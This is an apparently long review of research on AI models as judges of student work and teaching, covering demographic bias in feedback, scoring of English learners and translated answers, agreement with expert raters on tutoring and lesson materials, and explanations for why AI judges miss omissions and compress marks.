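Telling a model about a student can change its feedback on the same essay. For *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), researchers had four models comment on 600 essays by middle-school pupils, then submitted each essay 12 more times with details such as the writer's race, gender or motivation. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*, the models praised essays more when the writer was described as Black, and focused on correcting the English when the writer was described as Hispanic. Education Week (2026) quotes feedback asking a white student for "more specific evidence from the article".

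Extra praise may not help pupils, since they learn less about how to improve an essay when they get compliments in place of criticism. Schools can prevent this effect by leaving names and backgrounds out of the prompt, but Yang's team found that GPT-4o could sometimes recognise a non-native writer from clues in the writing itself.

### Science answers and other languages

A trained AI scorer can be as even-handed as its human markers when the test is not about language. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied short written answers to 21 questions from California's science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. The researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on human scores of 0, 1 or 2. On the questions with the most data, both the human markers and the model typically scored English learners 0.54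 points below other pupils.

If an AI judge shows the same score gap between groups as human markers do, that is reassuring only if the human marks are fair. Williamson notes that a scorer trained on human marks may learn the markers' biases, while a prompted model may have biases from its general training text. Guo and colleagues cite Wilson and Huang's study of writing tests, in which the automated system reproduced the human marks' bias against English learners but added none of its own.

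A smaller gap is not always fairer either, because it can come from worse scoring. On questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, Guo's team trained one version on those answers alone. The typical gap shrank from 0.49 points to 0.14, largely because the scoring was less accurate. Only 54% of scores matched the human score, compared with 76% for a version trained on the usual mix of pupils.

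Students may also answer in a language that the model handles less well than English. In *Investigating Bias*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) had AI judges rank solutions to 628 maths exercises in English, German and Arabic. The judges most often ranked the English solutions first, but AI models had written the solutions separately in each language, so the English ones may have been better.

In *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs* (Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, 2026), GPT-4o marked 1,016 real answers, written in Finnish, to a question about types of rainfall from Finland's national school-leaving exam. Its mark was within 2 points of the official one, on a scale from 0 to 15, for 75% of the answers. The researchers then translated the other 254 answers and the marking material into English and had GPT-4o mark those answers again, which raised the overall share within 2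 points to 85%.

Translation probably helped, since 53% of the re-marked answers moved closer to the official mark and only 15% moved further away. But re-marking only the worst disagreements exaggerates the benefit, because almost any change to the text or prompt will bring some of them closer. The 85% figure also depends on the assumption that the 762 answers already within 2 points would have stayed there in English, but GPT-4o never marked translations of them.

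## Can AI judges recognise good teaching?

AI judges can recognise many signs of good teaching, especially when experts have written down what to look for. In two recent studies, one of tutors' replies and one of teaching videos, an AI judge agreed with a group of experts about as closely as a single expert would. AI judges are worse at telling one competent lesson from another, and often give both nearly full marks. Teachers' numerical ratings can separate such lessons just as poorly, so the rubrics are partly responsible.

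### What teaching adds to correctness

A tutor's reply can be true, clear and complete and still be poor teaching. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an online maths lesson. The tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the pupil answers 99. GPT-4o wrote two possible replies. One explains that 6 times 9 is 54 and that adding 2 gives 56. The other asks the pupil to look again, work out 6 times 9 and then add 2.

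The first reply has no errors and leaves nothing out, but the pupil only has to read it. It also doesn't help the tutor find out what went wrong. The pupil may not know 6 times 9, may have added before multiplying, or may have guessed. The second reply makes the pupil do the work, and the pupil's next answer is likely to show which step went wrong.

A pupil who has failed three times and is about to give up may need to see a full solution, rather than a hint, before trying a similar problem. Choosing between the two takes pedagogical judgement, which means judging what will help a particular learner in a particular context. It also covers what the learner already knows, whether a task suits the age group, and whether a teacher can run it with the time and equipment available. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) point out in *EduPanel* that a mathematically detailed explanation of neural networks may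 help an advanced student but overwhelm a beginner, although it is equally accurate for both.

### Rating tutors' replies

Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o rate replies to pupils' mistakes from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. To check its ratings, they recruited eight people who had tutored maths for an average of nearly three years. Six of the eight rated each of 40 replies.

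| Quality | Rank correlation, GPT-4o with tutors' average | Reliability of tutors' average (two sets of 20 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.54 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Caring | 0.79 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Sounding human | 0.53 | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.81 and 0.77 |

GPT-4o agreed with the tutors more on caring than on usefulness. The tutors' average was about equally reliable for both, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that caring shows in the wording, while usefulness depends on what the pupil will do next. Some of the gap could also be chance, because there were only 40 replies.

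Even the usefulness result is better than it looks. GPT-4o's ratings had an ordinary correlation of 0.62 with the average of the six tutors' ratings, and the reliability figures imply that one more tutor's would have reached about 0.6. GPT-4o was helped by having its ratings averaged over ten runs and by a specific definition of usefulness. The definition the researchers had borrowed didn't explicitly penalise giving away the answer, so they added a sentence saying that useful replies guide pupils to correct themselves. The result shows that GPT-4o can apply that rule about as well as a tutor can, but it is weaker evidence of whether GPT-4o would recognise a pupil who needed the full solution.

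In the study, GPT-4o used 320 conversations to write advice on how expert tutors respond to mistakes. The main finding was that GPT-4o rated novices who read this advice higher than novices who read advice based on interviews with experts. But the clear gain was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies from novices given GPT-4o's advice opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". Pupils may appreciate the praise, but it is weak evidence that they would learn more.

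Other work on maths tutoring has succeeded by asking an AI judge about specific features of a reply. *LLM-As-A-Judge* (Burleigh, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 assessed feedback on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The rubric had five parts, including whether the feedback was correct, whether it revealed the answer and whether it diagnosed the error. GPT-4 matched human ratings 76% of the time. In another project, Thomas Christie trained GPT-3.5 on a small set of labelled examples to find "talk moves" in tutoring transcripts, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for accuracy. The trained model did better than a leading model of an older type.

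Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, also divide the task into parts. Their small model judges whether a tutor's reply identifies the mistake, locates it, offers guidance and gives the pupil something to act on. Extra training examples from a larger model raised its performance by up to 22.6 percentage points.

Whole conversations seem to be harder for AI judges to assess. Burleigh reports that GPT-4o mini gave most tutoring conversations positive ratings, even with a rubric. One conversation stopped as soon as the pupil gave a final answer. ChatGPT rated it "Good" because the tutor had not carried on, apparently assuming that the tutor had chosen to stop there when the conversation had been cut off. As with many of the faulty test questions, the judge did not notice that something was missing.

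### Evaluating school science units

In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two science-education experts to check AI evaluations of 12 American school science units. The units covered life, physical and earth sciences, and the researchers chose them for their high quality. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each unit from 0 to 3 on nine criteria from EQuIP, a rubric for science teaching materials. The criteria included scientific accuracy, relevance to pupils, use of pupils' own ideas, and opportunities for feedback. The models gave reasons for each score and suggested an improvement. The experts then accepted or rejected each part of the evaluations.

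| Model | Average score (0–3) | Scores accepted | Reasons accepted | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84% | 85% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37% | 82% | 81% |
| All three | 2.66 | 70% | 86% | 82% |

Gemini's result is less impressive than it seems. An average of 2.96 means that at most about five of its 108 scores were below the maximum. The experts would probably have been nearly as satisfied with a program that gave every unit a 3, so the study can't show whether Gemini would recognise a poor unit. The experts also saw the AI's evaluation before forming their own, which may have made them more willing to accept it, and they could accept a reason without noticing what it left out.

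The experts accepted most of Claude's reasons but rejected most of its scores. They seem to have agreed with its observations but not with how much those observations affected the score. In one lesson, pupils design insulation to keep a cup of water warm and use temperature readings to improve it. Claude gave the lesson a 1, partly because it did not require pupils to explain why their designs worked. Gemini gave it a 3, citing the way pupils analysed real data and revised their ideas. GPT-4o gave it a 2, with general praise and no specific evidence.

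Human experts can disagree in the same way. In another lesson, eight- and nine-year-olds build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave it a 3 because pupils predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because it never explicitly prompts pupils to use ideas such as force or balance, and worried that it could become "more of an arts-and-crafts exercise than a science investigation". Both descriptions could be accurate, but the experts differ over whether exploration counts as science before anyone has named the ideas involved. The second expert's objection is much like Claude's criticism of the insulation lesson, so Claude's low scores are not simply mistakes, even if these two experts usually found them too harsh.

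The experts agreed only modestly in their verdicts on the AI evaluations, with a kappa of 0.29 for physical science and just under 0.5 for the other two subjects.

One suggestion the expert rejected for the sculpture lesson shows that a model can overlook pupils' age. The model suggested ending the lesson by asking pupils how the three strands of the American science standards (scientific practices, core ideas and concepts that cut across subjects) had come together. The paper doesn't give the expert's reason, but the strands are mainly a planning tool for teachers, and few eight-year-olds would gain much from discussing them.

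### When every lesson gets top marks

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems for designing secondary maths and science activities. The first used a single simple prompt. The second passed the work along a chain of specialised AI agents, and the third had three agents criticise and revise each other's drafts. Twenty teachers and an AI judge scored the activities on four criteria: whether they served the learning objective, encouraged active learning, set out how the teacher would give feedback, and made clear how pupils should interact. The AI judge also used a rubric with 17 criteria.

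| Design system | Teachers' average (out of 11) | AI judge's average (out of 11) | AI judge, longer rubric (out of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 9.55 | 10.2 | 66.7 |
| Chain of agents | 9.05 | 10.1 | 67.5 |
| Agents that discuss drafts | 10.05 | 10.6 | 67.8 |

The AI judge gave full marks for the first two criteria to all 120 activities it scored, including 90 that the teachers did not see. The systems' scores were even closer together on the longer rubric, although it covered matters such as pupils' prior knowledge and barriers to taking part.

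The teachers' comments showed much clearer differences between the systems. Teachers found the single-prompt activities relevant but said that some had confusing warm-ups, unrealistic timings or handouts that needed a lot of editing. They praised the structure of the second system's activities but found some of them generic, and one did not adapt the work for different pupils as requested. They liked the third system's activities best. Their reasons included ready-to-use worksheets and a town-planning theme that gave geometry a purpose. Their main complaint was that some would take more than one lesson.

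The teachers' scores were far less conclusive than their comments and did not show a clear winner on their own. Only the scores for active learning differed significantly between systems, and agreement among the teachers was slightly below chance (a kappa of −0.016). Kappa can be low when most scores are high, and the teachers may not all have seen the same activities. On the shorter rubric, the AI judge ranked the three systems in the same order as the teachers did, but the margins were too small to mean much.

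Wang and colleagues conclude that the rubric missed much of what teachers value. That seems right, since its four criteria did not cover timing, originality or how much preparation an activity would need. The comparison is also a little unfair to the AI judge, because the researchers set its scores against the teachers' written comments. If asked for comments, the AI judge might also have flagged the unrealistic timings.

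AI judges do not always give high scores. GPT-5.2 was harsher than native speakers on the African-language tutors discussed earlier. But when an AI judge gives nearly everything top marks on a criterion, evaluators may be tempted to drop that criterion. Dong and colleagues began with 24 criteria for teaching videos and kept ten. Those they dropped included several on which their AI judge had given almost every video in a pilot the top score. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, saw similar reasoning in a team building a chatbot to advise university teachers. One developer said that if most scores were perfect, "maybe that criterion is not important".

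However, dropping the criterion could hide a weakness in the judge if the criterion is important and the judge can't detect differences between lessons. The pilot videos were of high quality and may have deserved their scores, so a better check would include some lessons that experts know to be poor.

On the ten criteria that remained, the AI judge for teaching videos did about as well as the median expert. Dong and colleagues gave it a description of the intended learner, including year group, attention span and gaps in knowledge. Twelve experts rated 12 videos without seeing the AI judge's scores. On a five-point scale, its scores differed from the experts' consensus by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.87 for the median expert. The consensus included the experts' own ratings, which gave them a slight advantage.

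### Turning teaching judgement into criteria

Experts can help an AI judge by writing down more of what they know, but this is difficult. The chatbot developers first wrote criteria themselves and found them too generic, so they held three workshops with pairs of teaching experts. The experts compared the AI judge's scores with their own views, then clarified the wording of the criteria and added guidance on context. According to Szymanski and colleagues, some experts struggled to remember that they were improving the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change affected the scores during the session, so most of their edits were small.

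*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) carried out this work on a much larger scale for English-language teaching. It uses 1,000 tasks, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback, to test how well AI models can support language teachers and learners. An AI judge compares each response with a reference answer and passes or fails it on three layers of criteria. Some criteria apply to every task, some to every task of one type, such as lesson plans, and some to a single task. The weight of a criterion can change with the setting.

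| Criterion | Points in one setting | Points in others |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the learner's age | 10 for primary pupils | 5 for secondary pupils, 2 for adults |
| Language suits the learner's level | 9 if the response is for the learner | 2 if it is for a teacher |
| Doesn't suit the resources available | −10 where resources are scarce | −5 where they are plentiful |
| Doesn't suit the teacher's experience | −10 for a new teacher | −5 for an experienced one |

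In one published example, a teacher wants a 45-minute lesson plan for teenagers, based on a text about AI in music. The ten criteria shown are worth 68 points. "Realistic timings" is worth 6, so a plan that failed only on timing would score 62/68, or 91%. If the judge also withheld the 10 points for a complete 45-minute plan, the score would fall to 52/68, or 76%. A teacher who ran out of time halfway through the lesson might mark it lower still. The weights make the scoring consistent, but only by fixing in advance how much an overrun matters in every lesson of this kind.

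Practitioners from 45 countries rated the criteria 4.18 out of 5 for adequacy. The AI judge agreed well with the practitioners' majority verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72 or 0.75 (the paper gives both figures). The practitioners agreed with one another at only 0.36 on a similar measure (their raw agreement was 90%), but a majority verdict is easier to match than an individual's. Practitioners judged that even the expert-reviewed model answers met only 81% of the criteria.

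The criteria still leave much for the judge to decide. A lesson plan must be "appropriate" for the students and "likely to engage" them, and the judge has to work out what that means for a given class. Edgell and colleagues ran 16 versions of the judge three times each on five tasks and examined 101 cases in which a verdict changed. In 41 cases, it was unclear how good a response had to be to pass. In another 21 the criterion was ambiguous, and in nine the judge mistook the intended audience, for example by confusing teacher and learner. The version they chose never changed its verdict in this test, but it still had to decide the same borderline cases.

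L2-Bench also judges only single responses. It can assess whether a tutor's first hint is sensible, but not what the tutor does when the pupil gets the answer wrong again.

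## Why do AI judges follow stated criteria but miss context?

The best-tested explanation is that AI judges are much better at checking what a text contains than at noticing what it lacks. The judge can look for what a stated criterion describes, but an expert often also knows from experience what should be there. Five other explanations are plausible. The judge may never have received the context, or the rubric may be unable to cover everything an expert uses. The model may interpret a criterion differently from an expert, or mistake surface signs for understanding. Models with similar training may also make the same errors. Several of these can contribute to one wrong mark, but they lead to different predictions, some of which have been tested in experiments.

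### The judge never received the context

A teacher marking an essay knows what the lectures covered, while an AI judge has only the prompt and its general training. If missing information were the whole problem, supplying it would let the model judge as well as experts do, and experts who saw only the prompt would do no better than the model.

Many comparisons give people and AI judges different information. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how researchers have used SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, with a written definition of fluency. Of three papers that tested AI judges on fluency, only one gave the judge that definition. The judges also saw the summaries singly or in pairs and used different scales. Some of the disagreement in such tests must come from these differences.

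The same problem affects *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them. Trained people also rated 60 of the interpretations, and they disagreed with Claude most about remarks with a non-literal or nuanced meaning. But they rated how well each sentence captured the speaker's intention, while one of Claude's criteria was "faithfulness", defined as adding nothing the context doesn't support. A good interpretation of an indirect remark has to go beyond the speaker's words, so a judge that applied this definition literally would give that interpretation a lower score.

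AI judges have sometimes done well when they had the same information as people. In the GCSE study described earlier, the models received the question and mark scheme, and the examiners presumably didn't know the pupils either. GPT-5 also judged cultural explanations well when its prompts contained the relevant norm. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because OpRaise's models did no better with the university's full rubric. In a medical-notes experiment described below, AI judges also missed most omissions even though they could compare the notes with the full source.

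### No rubric holds everything an expert uses

Royce Sadler, an education researcher at Griffith University in Australia, made this argument long before language models could mark essays. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), Sadler argues that any fixed list of criteria for marking open-ended work, such as essays and designs, will produce the wrong grade for some work, however carefully the teacher writes the list.

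The argument starts from what teachers notice as they mark. One piece of work may strike them as brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, while another does well on every criterion and is still mediocre. Sometimes the teacher can name the quality missing from the list, but using it would be unfair because students have been told which criteria will count. According to Sadler, teachers commonly solve this by adjusting the scores on the listed criteria until the total gives the grade they think the work deserves.

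Sadler argues that a rubric contains only a sample of the criteria that could matter. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists, and that collection was still incomplete. Whichever criteria a teacher chooses, some essays will have important qualities that the list leaves out. Criteria that look separate on paper also tend to overlap when markers apply them, and teachers interpret the same word differently. In notes for a keynote talk, Sadler concludes that marking by preset criteria will "often produce unsound judgments".

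An AI judge that follows a rubric faithfully can't override it when it seems to have failed, as a teacher can. If Sadler is right, AI judges should therefore agree most with experts where the criteria cover everything that matters. Sadler accepts that criteria can do this in some technical work, where a solution can be judged on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

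Sadler also proposes a test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. The list fails if anyone can find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not actually good. The paper does not run this test, and relies on conversations with academics and earlier research on judgement.

One reply is that experts can often write down more than they first do. Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ArguAgent* with 200 short arguments about whether all objects change shape when they collide. Four people scored the arguments from 0 to 4. They first discussed their disagreements over 21 arguments and agreed on five rules for unclear cases. One rule was to credit only what the student states, and another was that repeating the evidence doesn't count as reasoning.

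Some of the knowledge that seemed impossible to put into a rubric had just not been written down. With only the rubric, GPT-4o mini's scores agreed with the human scores at a QWK of 0.53. Adding the five rules, guidance on what counts as evidence, and a step-by-step procedure raised this to 0.69. Replacing the model with the much newer GPT-5.2 raised it only a little further, to 0.71.

This doesn't refute Sadler, who was writing about substantial and varied work. The arguments here were one to four sentences long, and the researchers had written them to imitate pupils. They also seem to have refined the prompt using the same answers they later tested it on, which would exaggerate the improvement.

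A more basic objection is that Sadler treats a teacher's overall impression as a better guide to the true grade than the rubric total, but admits it is unclear what a "true" grade could be. If two examiners have different overall impressions of an essay, at least one of them would make the grade worse by overriding the rubric.

### The model applies its own reading of a criterion

If a model interprets criteria in its own way, it should sometimes notice the same things as an expert and still give a different mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of AI judges on maths solutions, contains examples. The experts consistently withheld marks when a solution lacked a step that the rubric required, while the AI judge tended to be generous if the approach looked plausible or the final answer was right. In two of the published cases, the AI judge named the student's key error and still gave too many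 marks. Similarly, when experts checked Claude's reviews of science units, described earlier, they accepted most of its reasons but rejected most of its scores.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite broader research by Hu and colleagues, which found that models often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. The models also mixed up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. A judge that does this can give each criterion its own score without having assessed it separately.

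A criterion may allow more than one reading, which makes it hard to show that a model has misread it. In one answer from the Thai bar exam study, the student reached the right conclusions and explained an exception for people who act in good faith, but did not cite the section of the law containing it. One examiner decided that this made the reasoning unusable and gave the answer 1 mark. The other two treated it as a minor fault and gave 7 and 8. According to Akarajaradwong, both readings are consistent with the marking regulation. Three leading AI judges gave marks in between, and each named the missing section. They had seen the same fault as the examiners, but the regulation left open how many marks the answer should lose for it.

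Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that a model agreed well with experts when it only had to mark short science answers right or wrong, but agreed less as the rubric became more detailed. The model may set the boundaries between levels differently from the experts. The result is weak evidence for this, because any two markers have more chances to disagree when there are more levels.

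The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. The models took marks off essays for informal English despite an instruction to ignore style, but rewriting the essays in informal English may also have weakened their arguments.

### It takes keywords as signs of understanding

Xiaoming Zhai's research group at the University of Georgia has compared how people and models decide on a score. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) used 12 science questions for middle-school pupils. One asked them to show what happens to water particles at different temperatures. Experts had written a few scoring rules for each question. For example, the answer had to describe particles moving faster in hotter water. The researchers asked Mixtral, a downloadable model, to write its own rules and measured how well these matched the experts' rules. They then had Mixtral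 score pupils' answers using its own rules.

| Rules that Mixtral used for scoring | Match with experts' rules (F1) | Answers scored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| The experts' rules | 1.00 | 50% |
| Its own, after seeing experts' rules for other questions | 0.66 | 49% |
| Its own, after also seeing a description of each score level | 0.75 | 55% |
| Its own, after seeing experts' rules for other questions and some graded answers to this one | 0.35 | 48% |

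Giving Mixtral graded answers made its rules much less like the experts'. One of the resulting rules was "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating." ("Model" means the pupil's drawing or explanation.) A pupil could satisfy this rule by mentioning the right things without explaining how heat affects the particles. Zhai calls this kind of mistake "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). If a pupil mentions that the temperature rises, the AI grades the pupil as if they also knew that the particles speed up.

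Scoring accuracy hardly changed when the rules got worse, probably because pupils who use the right words usually understand the idea. Comparing an AI judge's scores with human scores may therefore not reveal that the judge relies on keywords. The problem would become serious if pupils learned to include the keywords without the reasoning.

There are two reasons for caution. Mixtral marked poorly without the rules, since 35% is about what guessing would achieve when most tasks have three levels and the test has equal numbers of answers at each. Also, the rules a model writes when asked may not be the ones it uses to score.

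Kleiman and colleagues, who belong to the same research centre, found similar errors in actual scores. Before they improved the prompt, GPT-4o mini scored arguments 0.85 levels too high on average. Its most common mistake was to count an elaborated claim as reasoning, and it also filled in logical steps that students had not stated. With the improved prompt, its scores were slightly too low on average. Changing the instructions can therefore correct at least some of the over-inferring.

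A judge that relies on expected wording will probably also give too little credit to students who understand an idea but express it badly. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports this pattern in a study of 116 physics explanations. General leniency could explain the inflated scores in Kleiman's study, but not this result.

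A direct test would add the right keywords to wrong explanations and remove them from correct ones. The rewriting experiments described earlier changed style instead, with mixed results.

### It has no expectation of what should be there

A reviewer can find a false statement by checking each sentence, but to notice an omission, they have to know or work out what a complete text would contain. If this explanation is right, AI judges should be much worse at finding omissions than errors, even when they have all the information they need, and they should improve if they first list what they expect the text to contain.

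*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested the simplest version of the task, noticing what is missing. Models received a document and a copy with parts deleted, and had to list the deletions. They did much worse at this than at finding added text, although a basic comparison program could have solved it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026; not the Fox who led the GCSE study) ran a more realistic experiment in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical notes. The researchers took accurate notes and made about 500 faulty versions, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an AI judge scored the notes with access to the full transcript. If a judge can detect a fault, it should give the faulty note a lower score than the accurate one.

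When a note contained added or altered facts, the judges scored it lower than the accurate note 79% to 94% of the time (counting ties as half). When facts were missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Asking the judges to check for completeness did not solve the problem. Those that gave a yes-or-no verdict then flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the accurate notes. A model from another company also detected added or altered facts more reliably than missing ones.

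The second prediction was also partly right. When the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and only 6% of the accurate ones. So a list of expected facts helps a good deal, but the judge still missed most of the omissions.

Human reviewers may not share AI judges' particular tendency to miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people seem to miss many problems of both kinds.

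There is similar evidence for answer keys. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers. Models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, or about three times as often after allowing for false alarms on correct keys (30 percentage points against 9). The models had the relevant knowledge, since they could usually tell whether a given answer belonged on the list and, where a simple rule defined the list, could write that rule almost perfectly.

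This explanation fits many of the failures described in earlier sections, including the AI judges' failure to notice missing examination findings in a medical question and their low recall for missing cultural context. It also fits the Thai bar exam, where the AI judges did notice a missing citation because they had a model answer to compare with.

However, none of these experiments used students' essays, and *AbsenceBench* lists missing reasoning steps in rubric-based marking as something it doesn't cover. The judges in the main medical-note tests also answered without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 when a short rule defined the complete list. No short rule defines a complete essay, so it is unclear how much reasoning would help an AI judge mark one.

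### Models with similar training share errors

Most leading models learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers train them in similar ways. This may give them the same blind spots, which would explain why they agree with one another more than with people and often make identical mistakes.

In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, models marking academic English by second-language writers agreed with each other more than with human markers in almost every comparison. The OpRaise models also tended to err in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Despite Jev's different design, the other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of its most confident mistakes on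 graded scales, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

Shared training is only one possible reason. All the judges read the same criteria, which the researchers had rewritten, while the human raters had followed the original instructions. If the rewritten criteria left out a rule that the raters used, every judge would make the same mistake whatever its training. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the judges may read criteria too literally or be reluctant to give top marks, and their data can't separate these causes. On a set of essays by English learners, the human labels put 36% of ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three ordinary judges put at most about 4% there. (Rounding half-marks up inflated the human figure somewhat.)

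One could test this by giving the same criteria to people with no training as raters. If they made the same mistakes as the models, the criteria would be the likely cause. If they didn't, shared training would become a more plausible explanation.

### Why cautious guessing compresses marks

None of these explanations directly accounts for range compression, but simple statistics can. Suppose a judge aims to minimise its average squared error. The true marks, which it can't see, have mean m and standard deviation σ. The judge has evidence z from the text, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which correlates with the true marks at r. It guesses m + bz and has to choose b, which is also the standard deviation of its guesses.

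Average squared error = σ² − 2brσ + b²

This is smallest when b = rσ, so the best guesses have r times the spread of the true marks. If r is 0.6 and the true marks have a standard deviation of 10, the guesses have a standard deviation of 6. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then 8 marks. A judge that spread its guesses as widely as the true marks would have a typical error of 8.9. Because the evidence is partly misleading, a judge reduces its typical error by giving the evidence less weight and guessing closer to the average.

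The effect on strong work is larger than the drop from 10 to 6 suggests. Because the evidence is imperfect, an essay whose true mark is 10 above the average will, on average, have evidence only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The judge multiplies this by 6, which puts the essay 3.6 marks above the average, fairly close to the two and a half to three marks found in the OpRaise data.

However, a prompted model may not work this way. To make the best guess, a judge has to know the average mark, the spread of marks and how reliable its evidence is. Older scoring software learns these from human-marked essays. If a model was never trained to minimise squared error on those marks, there is no reason to expect it to be cautious by the right amount. It might favour middling marks for some other reason, such as a general tendency to avoid extreme ones.

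The formula also fails some checks. It predicts that the ratio of the AI marks' spread to the human marks' spread will equal the correlation between the two sets of marks. But at Nottingham, Claude's ratio was 0.82, while no model's correlation with the human marks was above 0.46. The derivation therefore shows that a sensible judge could compress its marks, but it doesn't establish that language models compress theirs for the same reason.

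### Why repeat marking does not reveal these faults

An AI judge can have all these faults and still give perfectly repeatable marks. When it marks the same essay again, its prompt, its training and the gaps in its rubric are unchanged, so it can misread the same criterion, give credit for the same keyword and overlook the same omission.

The medical-note judges gave the same verdict on repeat runs 93% of the time, although they could barely detect omissions. Perplexity's Decider, another model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, gave identical verdicts and probabilities on every repeated case, but it matched the human label only 47% of the time on a set of essays by English learners in its standard set-up.

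Compression can make a judge look more consistent. Choi and colleagues give the example of a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. If it marks the same text twice, the two marks can never differ by more than two points, even if it ignores the text.

### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The explanation with the strongest evidence is that AI judges have difficulty noticing omissions. Researchers made the omissions themselves, so they knew what was missing, and they found the same weakness in different models and several kinds of material. Giving the judge a list of what to expect also reduced the problem, as expected if this explanation is right.

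Missing context comes second because adding the human markers' unwritten rules clearly improved the scores in *ArguAgent*, but full rubrics did not help with university essays. Reliance on surface signs is third. Models have erred in both directions it predicts, but the most detailed study of their scoring logic used one old model. The idea that models apply their own reading of a criterion is fourth because much of the evidence comes from individual cases where the rubric itself may have been unclear.

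Shared training ranks fifth. The shared errors are well documented, but no experiment has shown that training causes them. Sadler's claim that no list of criteria can ever be complete ranks last. It matches the experience of many teachers, but in *ArguAgent*, the closest thing to an experimental test, a longer list worked considerably better.

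## When an AI judge and an expert disagree, who is right?

The answer depends on what they disagree about. In at least one test with known answers, the best AI judges made fewer mistakes than experts. For school writing, teachers' slips seem to explain most of the very large disagreements, though that evidence comes from a company that sells AI judging. Smaller disagreements about essays are harder to settle, because qualified examiners often differ from each other as much.

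### How much do qualified markers differ?

Exam boards in England monitor marking with "seeds", answers to which senior examiners have already given a "definitive" mark. Examiners mark seeds in their ordinary work without knowing which answers they are. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marking decisions from 2017, almost all of them on seeds, to estimate how often students receive the grade that the definitive marks would give. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a maths qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason examiners depart from the definitive marks, since Ofqual reports that they have on average 10 years of examining experience and 20 of teaching.

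HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* counts any grade that differs from the definitive one as wrong. By that standard, about 80 of every 100 students who take A levels in English language, English literature and history get at least one wrong grade.

A different grade is not always a mistake, though. Rhead's team points out that some answers have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards' systems record only one. The definitive mark may be wrong if most examiners choose another. Grades also exaggerate small differences, because a single mark can move a student across a boundary. In every qualification, the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 95%.

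Random error in human marks limits how closely any judge can match them. Uto calculates this limit from the marks' reliability, the share of their variation that comes from real differences between essays. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, two human markers agree at an average QWK of 0.50, so about half the variation in a single marker's scores is error. Averaging two markers' scores halves the error variance and raises reliability to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. A perfect judge would agree with that average at √0.67, or 0.82, and a judge as error-prone as one human would agree at √(0.5 × 0.67), or 0.58.

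| Expected QWK | ELLIPSE | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| One human marker with another | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A judge as error-prone as one human, with the average of two | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| A perfect judge, with the average of two | 0.82 | 0.93 |

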